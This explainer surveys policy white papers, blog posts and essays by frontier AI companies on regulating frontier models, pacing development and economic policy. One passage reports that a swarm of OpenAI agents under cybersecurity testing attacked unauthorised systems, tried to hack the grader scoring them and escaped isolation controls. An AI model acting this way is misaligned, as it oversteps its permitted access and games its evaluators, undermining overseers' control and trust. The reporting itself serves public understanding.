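# Policy white papers and blog posts by frontier AI companies

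## What these publications are and who writes them

The companies that train the most capable AI systems also publish proposals for how governments should regulate, fund and use the technology. The main publishers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), Microsoft, and Meta. A company policy paper is any public policy proposal that an AI company publishes under its own name or its chief executive's. It may be called a white paper, blueprint, framework, agenda or essay, or appear as a blog post. No outside reviewer approves these papers before release, and the company usually stands to gain or lose from what it proposes. Many proposals concern "frontier developers", meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define this group by computing power and revenue.

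OpenAI's Economic Blueprint is a fair example of these publications. The company released it on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House, and Nover (2025), a journalist at GZERO, described it as a 15-page document. On the last page, OpenAI (2025) called it a "living document" that the company would update as it learned from its work with the US government. OpenAI made the first update on 20 February, adding proposals on training workers, according to a note under the release announcement (OpenAI, 2025). The revised edition, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), has 16 pages. One addition would let families spend tax-favoured education savings on courses for electricians and air-conditioning technicians. Chris Lehane, then the company's vice president for global affairs, signed the foreword, while the announcement lists the author only as "OpenAI".

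A living document is easy to correct, which is an advantage in a field that changes this quickly, but two people quoting "the Blueprint" may be quoting different versions.

### The forms and their authors

The blueprint or white paper is the most formal kind of publication. A policy or global affairs department usually produces it, and a senior executive may sign a foreword. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) has a foreword by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, who presented the contents as the company's ideas and suggestions. Companies write these papers mainly for governments and adapt the text to the government they are addressing. Microsoft, for example, later reissued the five-point plan from *Governing AI* for Japan. OpenAI used the same form for employment in *AI at Work* (2025) and for safety law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which has nine pages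 and no named author.

Blog posts are shorter and follow the news more closely. Some only announce a longer paper, as OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) did one day after the date on the blueprint's cover. Others make their own arguments. Lehane (2026), by then chief global affairs officer, wrote *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* in July 2026, while the Trump administration was still working out how to test models and members of Congress were circulating bill text. Much of his post addresses state legislators. He listed the elements he wanted their laws to share and warned them against adding others.

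Chief executives write essays, often on personal sites and in the first person. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the most prolific. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called his January 2026 essay a must-read, more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, opens with a slow-speaking tree from *The Lord of the Rings* and is plainly meant for general readers as well as officials. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on the newsletter platform Substack, calling for a US-led body to test frontier models.

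It makes sense to treat these essays as company policy papers, even where no department has its name on them. Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal alongside it, and the company's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, shares the essay's title. Hassabis signed his with his job title. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described his essay as a personal manifesto, but also reported that he had spent months briefing the administration, rival laboratories and European officials before he published it.

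Two other kinds are sent directly to government. One is a response to a request for information, in which an agency invites written comments from the public, including companies, before it makes a rule or plan. Lehane (2025) is OpenAI's response to the request on the national AI Action Plan, addressed to a named official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A notice on its first page permits the government to reuse the contents without attribution, so readers of the finished plan cannot rely on its text to show which ideas came from a company.

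Executives deliver testimony to a legislature in person. Altman (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee a written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, with about 50 references, all but a handful to OpenAI's own pages or to work by its staff. Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee ten weeks later, and the official record of that session, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), contains both the hearing and the submissions. Senators can question a witness at the hearing and afterwards in writing, whereas someone who publishes a blog post doesn't have to answer questions about it.

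Outsiders mostly can't see who approves a paper before it is published. A signature shows little more than which executive takes responsibility. At OpenAI, the chief economist reports to Lehane, according to Gizmodo's summary of reporting by the magazine WIRED, so economic research and policy advocacy have the same boss. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the WIRED article at more length. Four unnamed people told the magazine that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who was leaving the company, reportedly wrote to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and serving as a de facto advocacy arm.

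Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, gave a milder account in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, listing more freedom to publish among his reasons for leaving. He had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but had come to find OpenAI's too strict. These accounts concern research rather than policy papers, and the WIRED report relies largely on anonymous sources. They suggest that OpenAI reviews what its researchers release, but they don't show how Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta approve publications.

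### Documents that look similar

Companies also publish documents that a newcomer could mistake for policy papers. A safety framework explains how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its own models; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A system card describes a particular model's tests, abilities and limits. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes adding a risk report, at least every six months, on the dangers across all of a developer's models. These documents describe a company's conduct, and outsiders can hold the company to them. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks and model documentation, but no law requires a company to publish its views on what Congress should do.

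Anthropic uses the word "framework" both for a company's safety rules and for its own proposal to governments, so the word doesn't show which kind of document a paper is. Some papers combine the two. The first part of Microsoft's 2023 blueprint concerns public law, and the second describes how Microsoft governs its own AI work, a task assigned to nearly 350 employees.

Company researchers also write scientific papers. Some appear in peer-reviewed journals and conferences, and others are first released as preprints, before review. In his testimony, Altman cited a preprint on the effect of language models on jobs. Think tanks publish policy proposals and critiques from outside the companies. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology published a commentary that discussed OpenAI's 2026 blueprint alongside that week's White House executive order and a draft bill in the House. A think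 tank may have its own interests, such as those tied to its donors, but it does not sell the models it writes about.

Even AGORA, a public database of laws and other AI governance documents, can blur these distinctions. AGORA's *AI in America* (2025), its entry for OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, describes the Blueprint as if it were a law. The entry gives 13 January 2025 as the date the Blueprint was both "proposed" and "enacted", names a private-sector company as the enacting body, and classes the text as applying mainly to the government. These labels presumably come from a template built for statutes. The entry also mentions peer review, but this means that a second AGORA editor will check the database's summary, not OpenAI's arguments. The stored text is the January version, without the February additions.

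### Peer review and conflicts of interest

In formal peer review, a journal or conference editor sends a manuscript to specialists who had no part in the work. These reviewers look for mistakes in the method and conclusions that go further than the evidence, and the editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Reviewers seldom rerun an analysis, so errors get through. Many journals also require a conflict-of-interest disclosure, in which authors declare their employers, funders, shareholdings and anything else that might bias them.

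Company policy papers normally have neither peer review nor a disclosure of interests. Most government white papers and think-tank reports skip peer review too, and reviewers could not settle a question of values such as how much risk a country should accept. The missing disclosure probably matters more. The cover names the interested party, but readers may not know what it has at stake at the time. When Anthropic released its framework on 10 June 2026, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which readers could learn from the Reuters report *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026). Companies do volunteer some of this information. Amodei, for example, told his readers that Anthropic intended to put substantial money behind its proposals.

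### Terms from American government

Most of these papers address the United States, and much of the argument is about federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can state this explicitly in a statute, or courts can infer it. A preemption clause might displace only state rules on testing models for catastrophic risks, or it could displace state law on AI generally. Preemption gives developers one set of rules instead of fifty, but states lose the power to act if the federal rules turn out to be weak.

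OpenAI uses its own term, "reverse federalism," for one route to a national rule, in which several states pass similar laws and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. It has California, New York and Illinois in mind.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the federal body that tests frontier models. Lehane says it began under President Biden and grew stronger under President Trump. Developers have voluntarily worked with it to test models before release. In June 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress to make CAISI permanent and to give it clear legal powers and enough money.

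A discussion draft is bill text that members of Congress circulate for comment before they introduce it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one in June 2026, in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. No one has to vote on a discussion draft, and its sponsors can rewrite it without any formal procedure, so this is a convenient stage for a company to offer wording.

### From 2023 to 2026

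The papers have grown more specific over time, as the main steps show:

- 16 May 2023: Altman asks senators to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability.
- 25 May 2023: Microsoft publishes its five-point blueprint, with a new agency and licences for highly capable models.
- 25 July 2023: Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, recommends mandatory tests and audits, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in charge.
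- 13 January 2025: OpenAI releases the Economic Blueprint, which pairs voluntary federal testing with preemption.
- 13 March 2025: OpenAI answers the request for information on the AI Action Plan.
- May 2025: Altman tells senators he wants "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a change of tone that Fortune (2025) sets against his 2023 appearance.
- 2 June 2026: OpenAI proposes a federal safety law built on three state laws.
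- 10 June 2026: Anthropic publishes its framework, with definitions and numerical thresholds.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.
- September 2026: OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourns, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The proposals have become more specific about which companies a law should cover. In 2023 Altman wrote only of "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Three years later Anthropic proposed to cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, provided the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A legislative drafter could copy parts of the Anthropic document almost unchanged. It defines a "critical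 safety incident" in four lettered clauses and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting one.

Amodei has explained the earlier vagueness. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that detailed rules might have missed the real dangers while creating pointless paperwork. Some recent papers are still less exact than others. OpenAI wants a legal time limit on government evaluations but doesn't say how many days, and it describes its recommendations as guiding principles. Hassabis would let the new standards body define what counts as a frontier model.

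More detailed proposals have not always been stricter. In 2023 Altman was willing to have the government license powerful models. Under OpenAI's much more detailed 2026 plan, CAISI would evaluate them and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release them.

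## What five companies have proposed for regulating frontier AI

The five companies disagree most about what a government should be able to do when it thinks a new model is too dangerous. Microsoft's 2023 plan would have let a regulator refuse to license the model. Anthropic wants the government to have some power to block a release, while OpenAI wants it to test the model and leave the decision to the developer. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects review before release.

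They are closer on disclosure and outside checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both want the law to require published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside assessment and protection for employees who report dangers, and Google accepts annual audits. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, charted the positions of all five. On five basic questions, the companies' answers are:

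| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (2026) | Google | Meta | Microsoft (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those above 10²⁵ training operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | "Large" developers and the "most capable" models | Those about to release a "significantly more capable" model | Frontier laboratories | Makers of highly capable models, and data centres that train them |
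| Who tests? | The developer, then an independent evaluator | CAISI, before release | The developer certifies its own model | The government, during training | Outside testers, as part of licensing |
| May government block a release? | Yes, with optional limits | No | No discretionary power | No review before release | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Who audits, and who pays? | Independent evaluators, preferably with government or pooled money | Auditors that the developer hires, plus certified assessors | Established audit firms; industry funds the supervising body | No mention of audits | No separate audit system |
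| What happens to state law? | It stands unless a federal law is at least as strong | Congress overrides it on frontier safety after passing a comprehensive law | No explicit position | None in the chart | None in the chart |
| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Pielemeier and colleagues | Pielemeier and colleagues | Pielemeier and colleagues |

### The November comparison

Pielemeier and colleagues published their chart in Tech Policy Press on 2 November 2026, as part of a project on public participation in AI governance. They sorted the contents of one to three documents from each company under pacing (whether to slow or halt development), the duties of developers, and collective action among companies and governments. Their notes are in a public spreadsheet, and they describe the work as an initial compilation that they will update. They think the most consequential disagreement is over slowing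 or stopping frontier development. They themselves want rules that are based on human rights and make clear who is liable for harm.

Their choice of documents affected the results. For OpenAI, they used the company's public policy agenda and Lehane's July essay on reverse federalism, and reported that OpenAI had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. But OpenAI had said in its June blueprint, which they did not use, that CAISI should not have this power. For Microsoft, they relied on a document from 2023. This makes Microsoft look the most supportive of regulation among the five, but Altman was also open to licences in 2023, so an OpenAI entry from that year would have looked much the same.

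Comparing texts is a good way to find out what a company asks for. It can also show what a company leaves out. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention outside audits, but he may oppose them, or he may have omitted them because the essay was mainly about something else. The texts alone don't show why a company took a position or whether any legislator acted on it.

### Anthropic

A year before its framework, Anthropic asked for much less. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed only disclosure requirements. Large developers would publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and would certify their own compliance. Lying about compliance would become illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. No outside evaluator would check the developer's work, and no agency could stop a release. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially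 counterproductive" because evaluation methods went out of date within months.

Amodei said the evidence had changed. He pointed above all to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Its skill at finding weaknesses in software had convinced him that AI was now a matter of national strategy, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He wanted AI to be regulated like aircraft, with mandatory testing and an agency that could block or reverse an unsafe release. But the older objection remains. Anthropic is asking for binding rules even though it concedes in the framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist yet.

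Anthropic would apply those rules only to a developer that crosses both a computing threshold and a financial one. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earned $200 million a year from AI and spent $600 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous the model. The financial test spares smaller firms the cost of compliance, but a capable model from a laboratory that spends relatively little could escape the rules. Anthropic expects that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. It also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The revenue threshold is now five times the annual figure of about $100 million that Anthropic suggested as a possible cut-off in 2025.

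The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. The 2025 proposal also named chemical, radiological and nuclear harms, but not cyberattacks.

Developers would run their own tests first. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to give at least one independent evaluator access to its most capable models and to unredacted copies of its latest risk report and system cards. The evaluator would publish a review of whether the risk report was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and where the evaluator disagreed with the developer. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's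 conduct during the review.

Payment is a weak point in any arrangement like this, since an evaluator that depends on developers for work has a reason to please them. Pielemeier and colleagues say Anthropic gives the most detail of the five companies on evaluators' independence. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund, having officials rate them, and randomly assigning highly rated ones in high-stakes cases. Most of these are options, but it would firmly require that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. If Congress adopted only that requirement, a developer could still choose its own evaluator and might be able to pay it, depending on how the law defined a financial interest.

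Anthropic is also less definite about blocking than the chart suggests. Pielemeier and colleagues describe a new agency with explicit power to test models and block their release. In the framework, Anthropic puts the blocking power under "possible approaches" and says that legislators could begin with something lighter. An agency would act when it found one of these failures:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
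- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

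One optional safeguard, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would considerably narrow this power by preventing the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. If a developer and its evaluator both considered a model safe, but the agency's scientists thought it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the agency could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. But if the review was sound in those respects, the model would stay on the market. Another option would make the agency go to court for every remedy, with a faster route for imminent dangers. These limits address a reasonable fear that officials might use the power to punish a company they dislike. They would also make the evaluator's verdict close to decisive, which makes it more important to settle who pays the evaluator.

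Anthropic argues that Congress should preempt state laws only if it enacts a regime that matches or exceeds the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, the federal law should override only state rules on the same specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. People could still sue under state law, and following the federal rules would not give a company immunity.

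### OpenAI

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June is stricter than Anthropic's framework in one respect. It would have a federal agency, CAISI, test the most capable models before the public can use them, whereas Anthropic asks for regular outside evaluation without tying it to each release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the law would set thresholds for when a later version needed a new evaluation.

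CAISI's recommendations would not bind the developer, which would only have to publish the findings and explain its response. In the virus case, the government scientists' objection would become public and the company would face pressure from customers, journalists and possibly litigants, but CAISI could not order it to stop. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and should not depend on a single gatekeeper. It also values releasing models in stages and learning from each one. This is a fair argument against giving one office a monopoly on testing, but a less persuasive one against letting anyone act on the results.

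If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from an open-ended wait, but mandatory testing would then depend on CAISI's budget, and Congress could weaken the rule without repealing it by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI does ask for funding for CAISI, along with faster hiring, access to classified computing and a director who reports to a cabinet member. Its proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had skipped a recognised safety evaluation, which would give the government some leverage as a customer.

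OpenAI disagreed with the White House in choosing CAISI. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that an executive order that week had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI preferred civilian scientists.

In addition to CAISI's tests, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its safety framework and internal controls. Organisations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments of the models the developer uses only internally, its security, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI suggests that recursive self-improvement may become the defining safety issue of the coming decade, and that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. It proposes common audit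 standards and grants for new assessment organisations, but not the pooled fund or random assignment that Anthropic describes.

OpenAI gives no figures for "large" or "most capable", so legislators would have to decide who is covered. They could start from the three state laws OpenAI wants to build on. OpenAI's list of risks is somewhat longer than Anthropic's because it includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

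OpenAI (2026) repeated the main points a day later in its public policy agenda, which also covers teenagers' safety, schools, energy and deepfakes. In both documents, OpenAI supports preempting state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. States would keep authority over matters such as youth protection and electricity, and the blueprint rules out blanket protection from liability. Anthropic also wants the federal framework to come before preemption, but OpenAI's condition is easier to meet, because its own plan would presumably count as comprehensive. If a state had given its officials the power to halt a dangerous release, a federal law based on OpenAI's plan could remove that power without giving it to anyone else, which Anthropic's condition would rule out.

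Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presented OpenAI's September request to Congress as a reversal. The request did reverse the Economic Blueprint's position that testing should be voluntary, but OpenAI had already proposed mandatory evaluation in June. The Next Web reported that the September request included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which could mean that a model must be tested before release or that it must pass the test. In June, OpenAI had wanted to require only that the test take place. The company also endorsed a measure that month to require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

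### Google, Meta and Microsoft

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO, which closely resembles the industry-funded, federally supervised body in Hassabis's July essay. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, a developer would certify its own model to FARO before a "significantly more capable" release, and Google presents this as an alternative to letting the government block releases at its discretion.

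American finance already has a regulator of this type. Brokerage firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the Trump administration might soon converge on something similar for frontier AI, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices being made at the time. An industry-funded body can afford specialists whom a government office would struggle to hire, but its money comes from the firms it is supposed to discipline. FINRA can fine firms and expel them from the business. Self-certification would need comparable penalties, because otherwise a developer that was wrong or dishonest about its model would have little to lose.

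Under Google's proposal, established audit firms would also examine developers every year. At first, they would mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process, and the company would have three procedural protections during the audit. Such an audit could show that a developer had skipped its own tests, but not that the tests were too easy. OpenAI's proposed annual audit has the same limitation, though its separate technical assessments would partly make up for it. Google appears to defer to federal authority over national security and takes no explicit position on whether federal law should preempt state law. It also joined a July 2026 statement supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Checks on these models are most useful before release because no regulator can recall them afterward.

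Zuckerberg puts more weight on speed. His essay *The Future Is for Everyone* argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Companies would instead give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials would see a model earlier than under OpenAI's plan, and testing need not hold up the release. However, a partly trained model may lack abilities that appear later, and it would not yet have the finished product's safeguards. If officials saw early signs of the virus problem, they could warn the company, but no review would follow before the model went on sale.

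Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in Zuckerberg's essay and little about transparency reports. Zuckerberg does ask for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents, which none of the other four companies does explicitly. More broadly, he wants to spread very capable AI widely, for the sake of a "balance of power that favors individuals". He concentrates on cooperation between laboratories and the US government and does not discuss other countries.

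Microsoft published *Governing AI* six months after ChatGPT's release. The paper proposed licences for data centres as well as the models trained in them, and would have required developers to give advance notice of large training runs. Licensing would have included outside testing. In the virus case, the regulator could have withheld the licence. Operators of critical infrastructure would have had "safety brakes" to disengage a system that misbehaved. Microsoft also wanted companies to know their cloud, their customers and their content, duties it abbreviated to KY3C, and it proposed annual transparency reports.

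Among the 2026 proposals, Anthropic's comes closest to licensing, but it would let a developer release a model without the prior permission a licence requires, unless the agency finds a violation. Microsoft's Brad Smith has more recently criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Pielemeier and colleagues cite no later Microsoft plan, so their chart is weak evidence that the company still wants licences.

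### Slowing the whole field

In September the debate shifted from individual models to the overall speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. OpenAI gave its own account the following month in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It wrote that the models were undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards and got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them.

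The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered this as his own opinion, and much of the urgency in his argument depends on it.

By pacing, he meant that companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. Trying to do so would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers have plenty to work on with current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

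His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
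3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators. They would see considerably more than the evaluators in the June framework, who mainly review a developer's reports and question its staff. The rest of the plan depends on other companies and governments. Amodei acknowledged some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. For the international step, Pielemeier and colleagues list a possible treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, similar to SALT, the arms-limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

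Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. He questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up commercial advantage. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current place also benefits the leading company commercially. The safety argument may still be right. Amodei also asked governments to require embedded evaluators at rival companies, so he was not relying on self-regulation alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, later outlined legislation that would include speed limits.

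Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. OpenAI's own texts then moved towards pacing, but not consistently. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for shared national and international standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. It also named building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's main goals. OpenAI intended to work with this system on AI safety and to keep people involved, but Amodei had given AI that builds better AI as one of his two reasons for slowing down. In October OpenAI made pacing the third part of its policy programme and promised concrete proposals soon.

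On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The June blueprint had asked the government to measure self-improvement and advise policymakers, but had not proposed a limit on capability. Unless companies keep to such a limit voluntarily, somebody will need the authority to stop a release, and in June OpenAI did not want CAISI to have that authority.

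## Economic blueprints and the interests of their authors

AI companies have also published economic plans that cover who should pay for data centres and power plants, what governments should tax, and how to support people who lose work to AI. Most proposals in these plans would move money from one group to another, so it is easier to see what the company would gain or lose from them than from a rule on safety testing.

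### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 used the history of the car to argue that Washington should support AI's development. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag and set a speed limit of 4 miles per hour, whereas American governments built roads and eventually a national highway system. OpenAI asked for much more federal spending on power and data lines, faster permits in "AI Economic Zones", and public guarantees for infrastructure. It also wanted developers to be free to train models on publicly available information and to export them to allies. Its main reason for urgency was competition with China. OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and warned that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not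 attract it.

OpenAI's second economic paper, a 13-page document published on 6 April 2026, is about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes each proposal in one line. Eleven are economic, including a public wealth fund, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and a "Right to AI" that would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure. On the launch page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory" and asked for comments. It had received more than 400 by 9 June.

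One proposal would give workers a share of the gains from AI through shorter hours. According to Energy Connects' *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*, OpenAI would encourage employers to try a four-day week as long as output did not fall. To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, workers must produce 25% more per hour. The employer would give up the extra output that AI could have brought, but would be no worse off than before.

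Anthropic (2026) grouped the proposals in its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, by how high unemployment rises. With unemployment at about 5%, Anthropic wants the government to widen access to the investment accounts the state now opens for children at birth, and to let those accounts hold shares in AI companies. It also proposes tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff when they adopt AI, and wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. If a programme covered half the gap, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year for a limited time.

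At about 10% unemployment, longer unemployment benefits would start automatically. Anthropic would also support regulation to slow the rate at which firms replace workers, if it applied to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, governments might need new taxes and a universal basic income, but Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies. The article adds further down that his proposal applied only if AI had permanently reduced the demand for labour.

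### The companies' finances

Both companies were raising very large sums when they published these papers. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and released its industrial policy paper in early April. In June, it took its first formal step towards selling shares to the public, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI's net loss rose from $5 billion to about $39 billion in 2025. Delo.ua's *Творець ChatGPT вийде на біржу зі збитком у 39 мільярдів доларів*, a Ukrainian business report, attributed the increase to a change in the company's valuation, so the loss is a poor guide to how much cash OpenAI was spending.

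Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and published its economic framework the following month. The Inquirer put the company's 2025 net loss at almost $42 billion, but also reported positive adjusted operating income for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic began trading on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Much of the money is already committed to computing. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, by the software vendor AllMind, counted more than $180 billion of such commitments in Anthropic's own announcements.

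A company in this position benefits when people believe that AI will transform the economy, because that belief supports its share price. It also needs voters and politicians to tolerate the transformation. An economic policy paper can help with both, whatever its authors believe.

### Who would pay and who would gain

The effects of the main proposals on their authors vary a good deal:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would gain | Effect on the author's business | Source |
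|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal guarantees for AI infrastructure | Taxpayers, if projects fail | Builders, lenders, AI companies, some other power users | Helps | OpenAI |
| Freedom to train on public material | Rights holders who lose licence fees | AI developers and their users | Helps | OpenAI |
| Computing power for public universities | AI companies | Students, researchers, local industries | Costs money, but may win future customers | OpenAI |
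| "Right to AI" | Governments, or AI companies if they must cut prices | Schools, small firms, people without access | Helps if governments pay | OpenAI |
| Public wealth fund | Undecided | All citizens | Depends on who funds it | OpenAI |
| Higher taxes on capital and AI returns | Investors, profitable firms, firms that automate | People who rely on public programmes | Hurts, though partly later | OpenAI |
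| Wage insurance | Government | Displaced workers | Little direct effect | Anthropic |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | Taxpayers | Employers that adopt AI, and their staff | Probably helps | Anthropic |
| AI shares in personal accounts | Taxpayers or existing shareholders | Account holders | Depends on who supplies the shares | Anthropic |
| Limits on the pace of job displacement | AI companies and their customers | Workers at risk | Hurts | Anthropic |

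A firm would earn the tax credit by redeploying workers while adopting AI, so part of the subsidy would lower the cost of becoming Anthropic's customer. The personal accounts can currently hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's summary. Existing shareholders would benefit from the extra demand if the government bought AI shares for the accounts at the market price, but they would bear the cost if the companies donated the shares.

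Microsoft, Google and Meta have much the same interest as OpenAI in cheap power and free training data. Their interests differ from OpenAI's on tax, because all three already make large profits and would immediately pay more under a higher corporate rate.

An author's interest in a proposal is a reason to look for costs and alternatives that the author left out, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. Whether wage insurance gets people back to work at a reasonable cost doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and a country may need a new power line even if an AI company would profit from it. A proposal also isn't good just because it goes against its author's interests. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, attacked OpenAI's tax ideas on their merits, citing Cato Institute research that links higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents. It also argued that governments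 with badly underfunded pension plans should not manage still more capital.

### Public money for data centres and power

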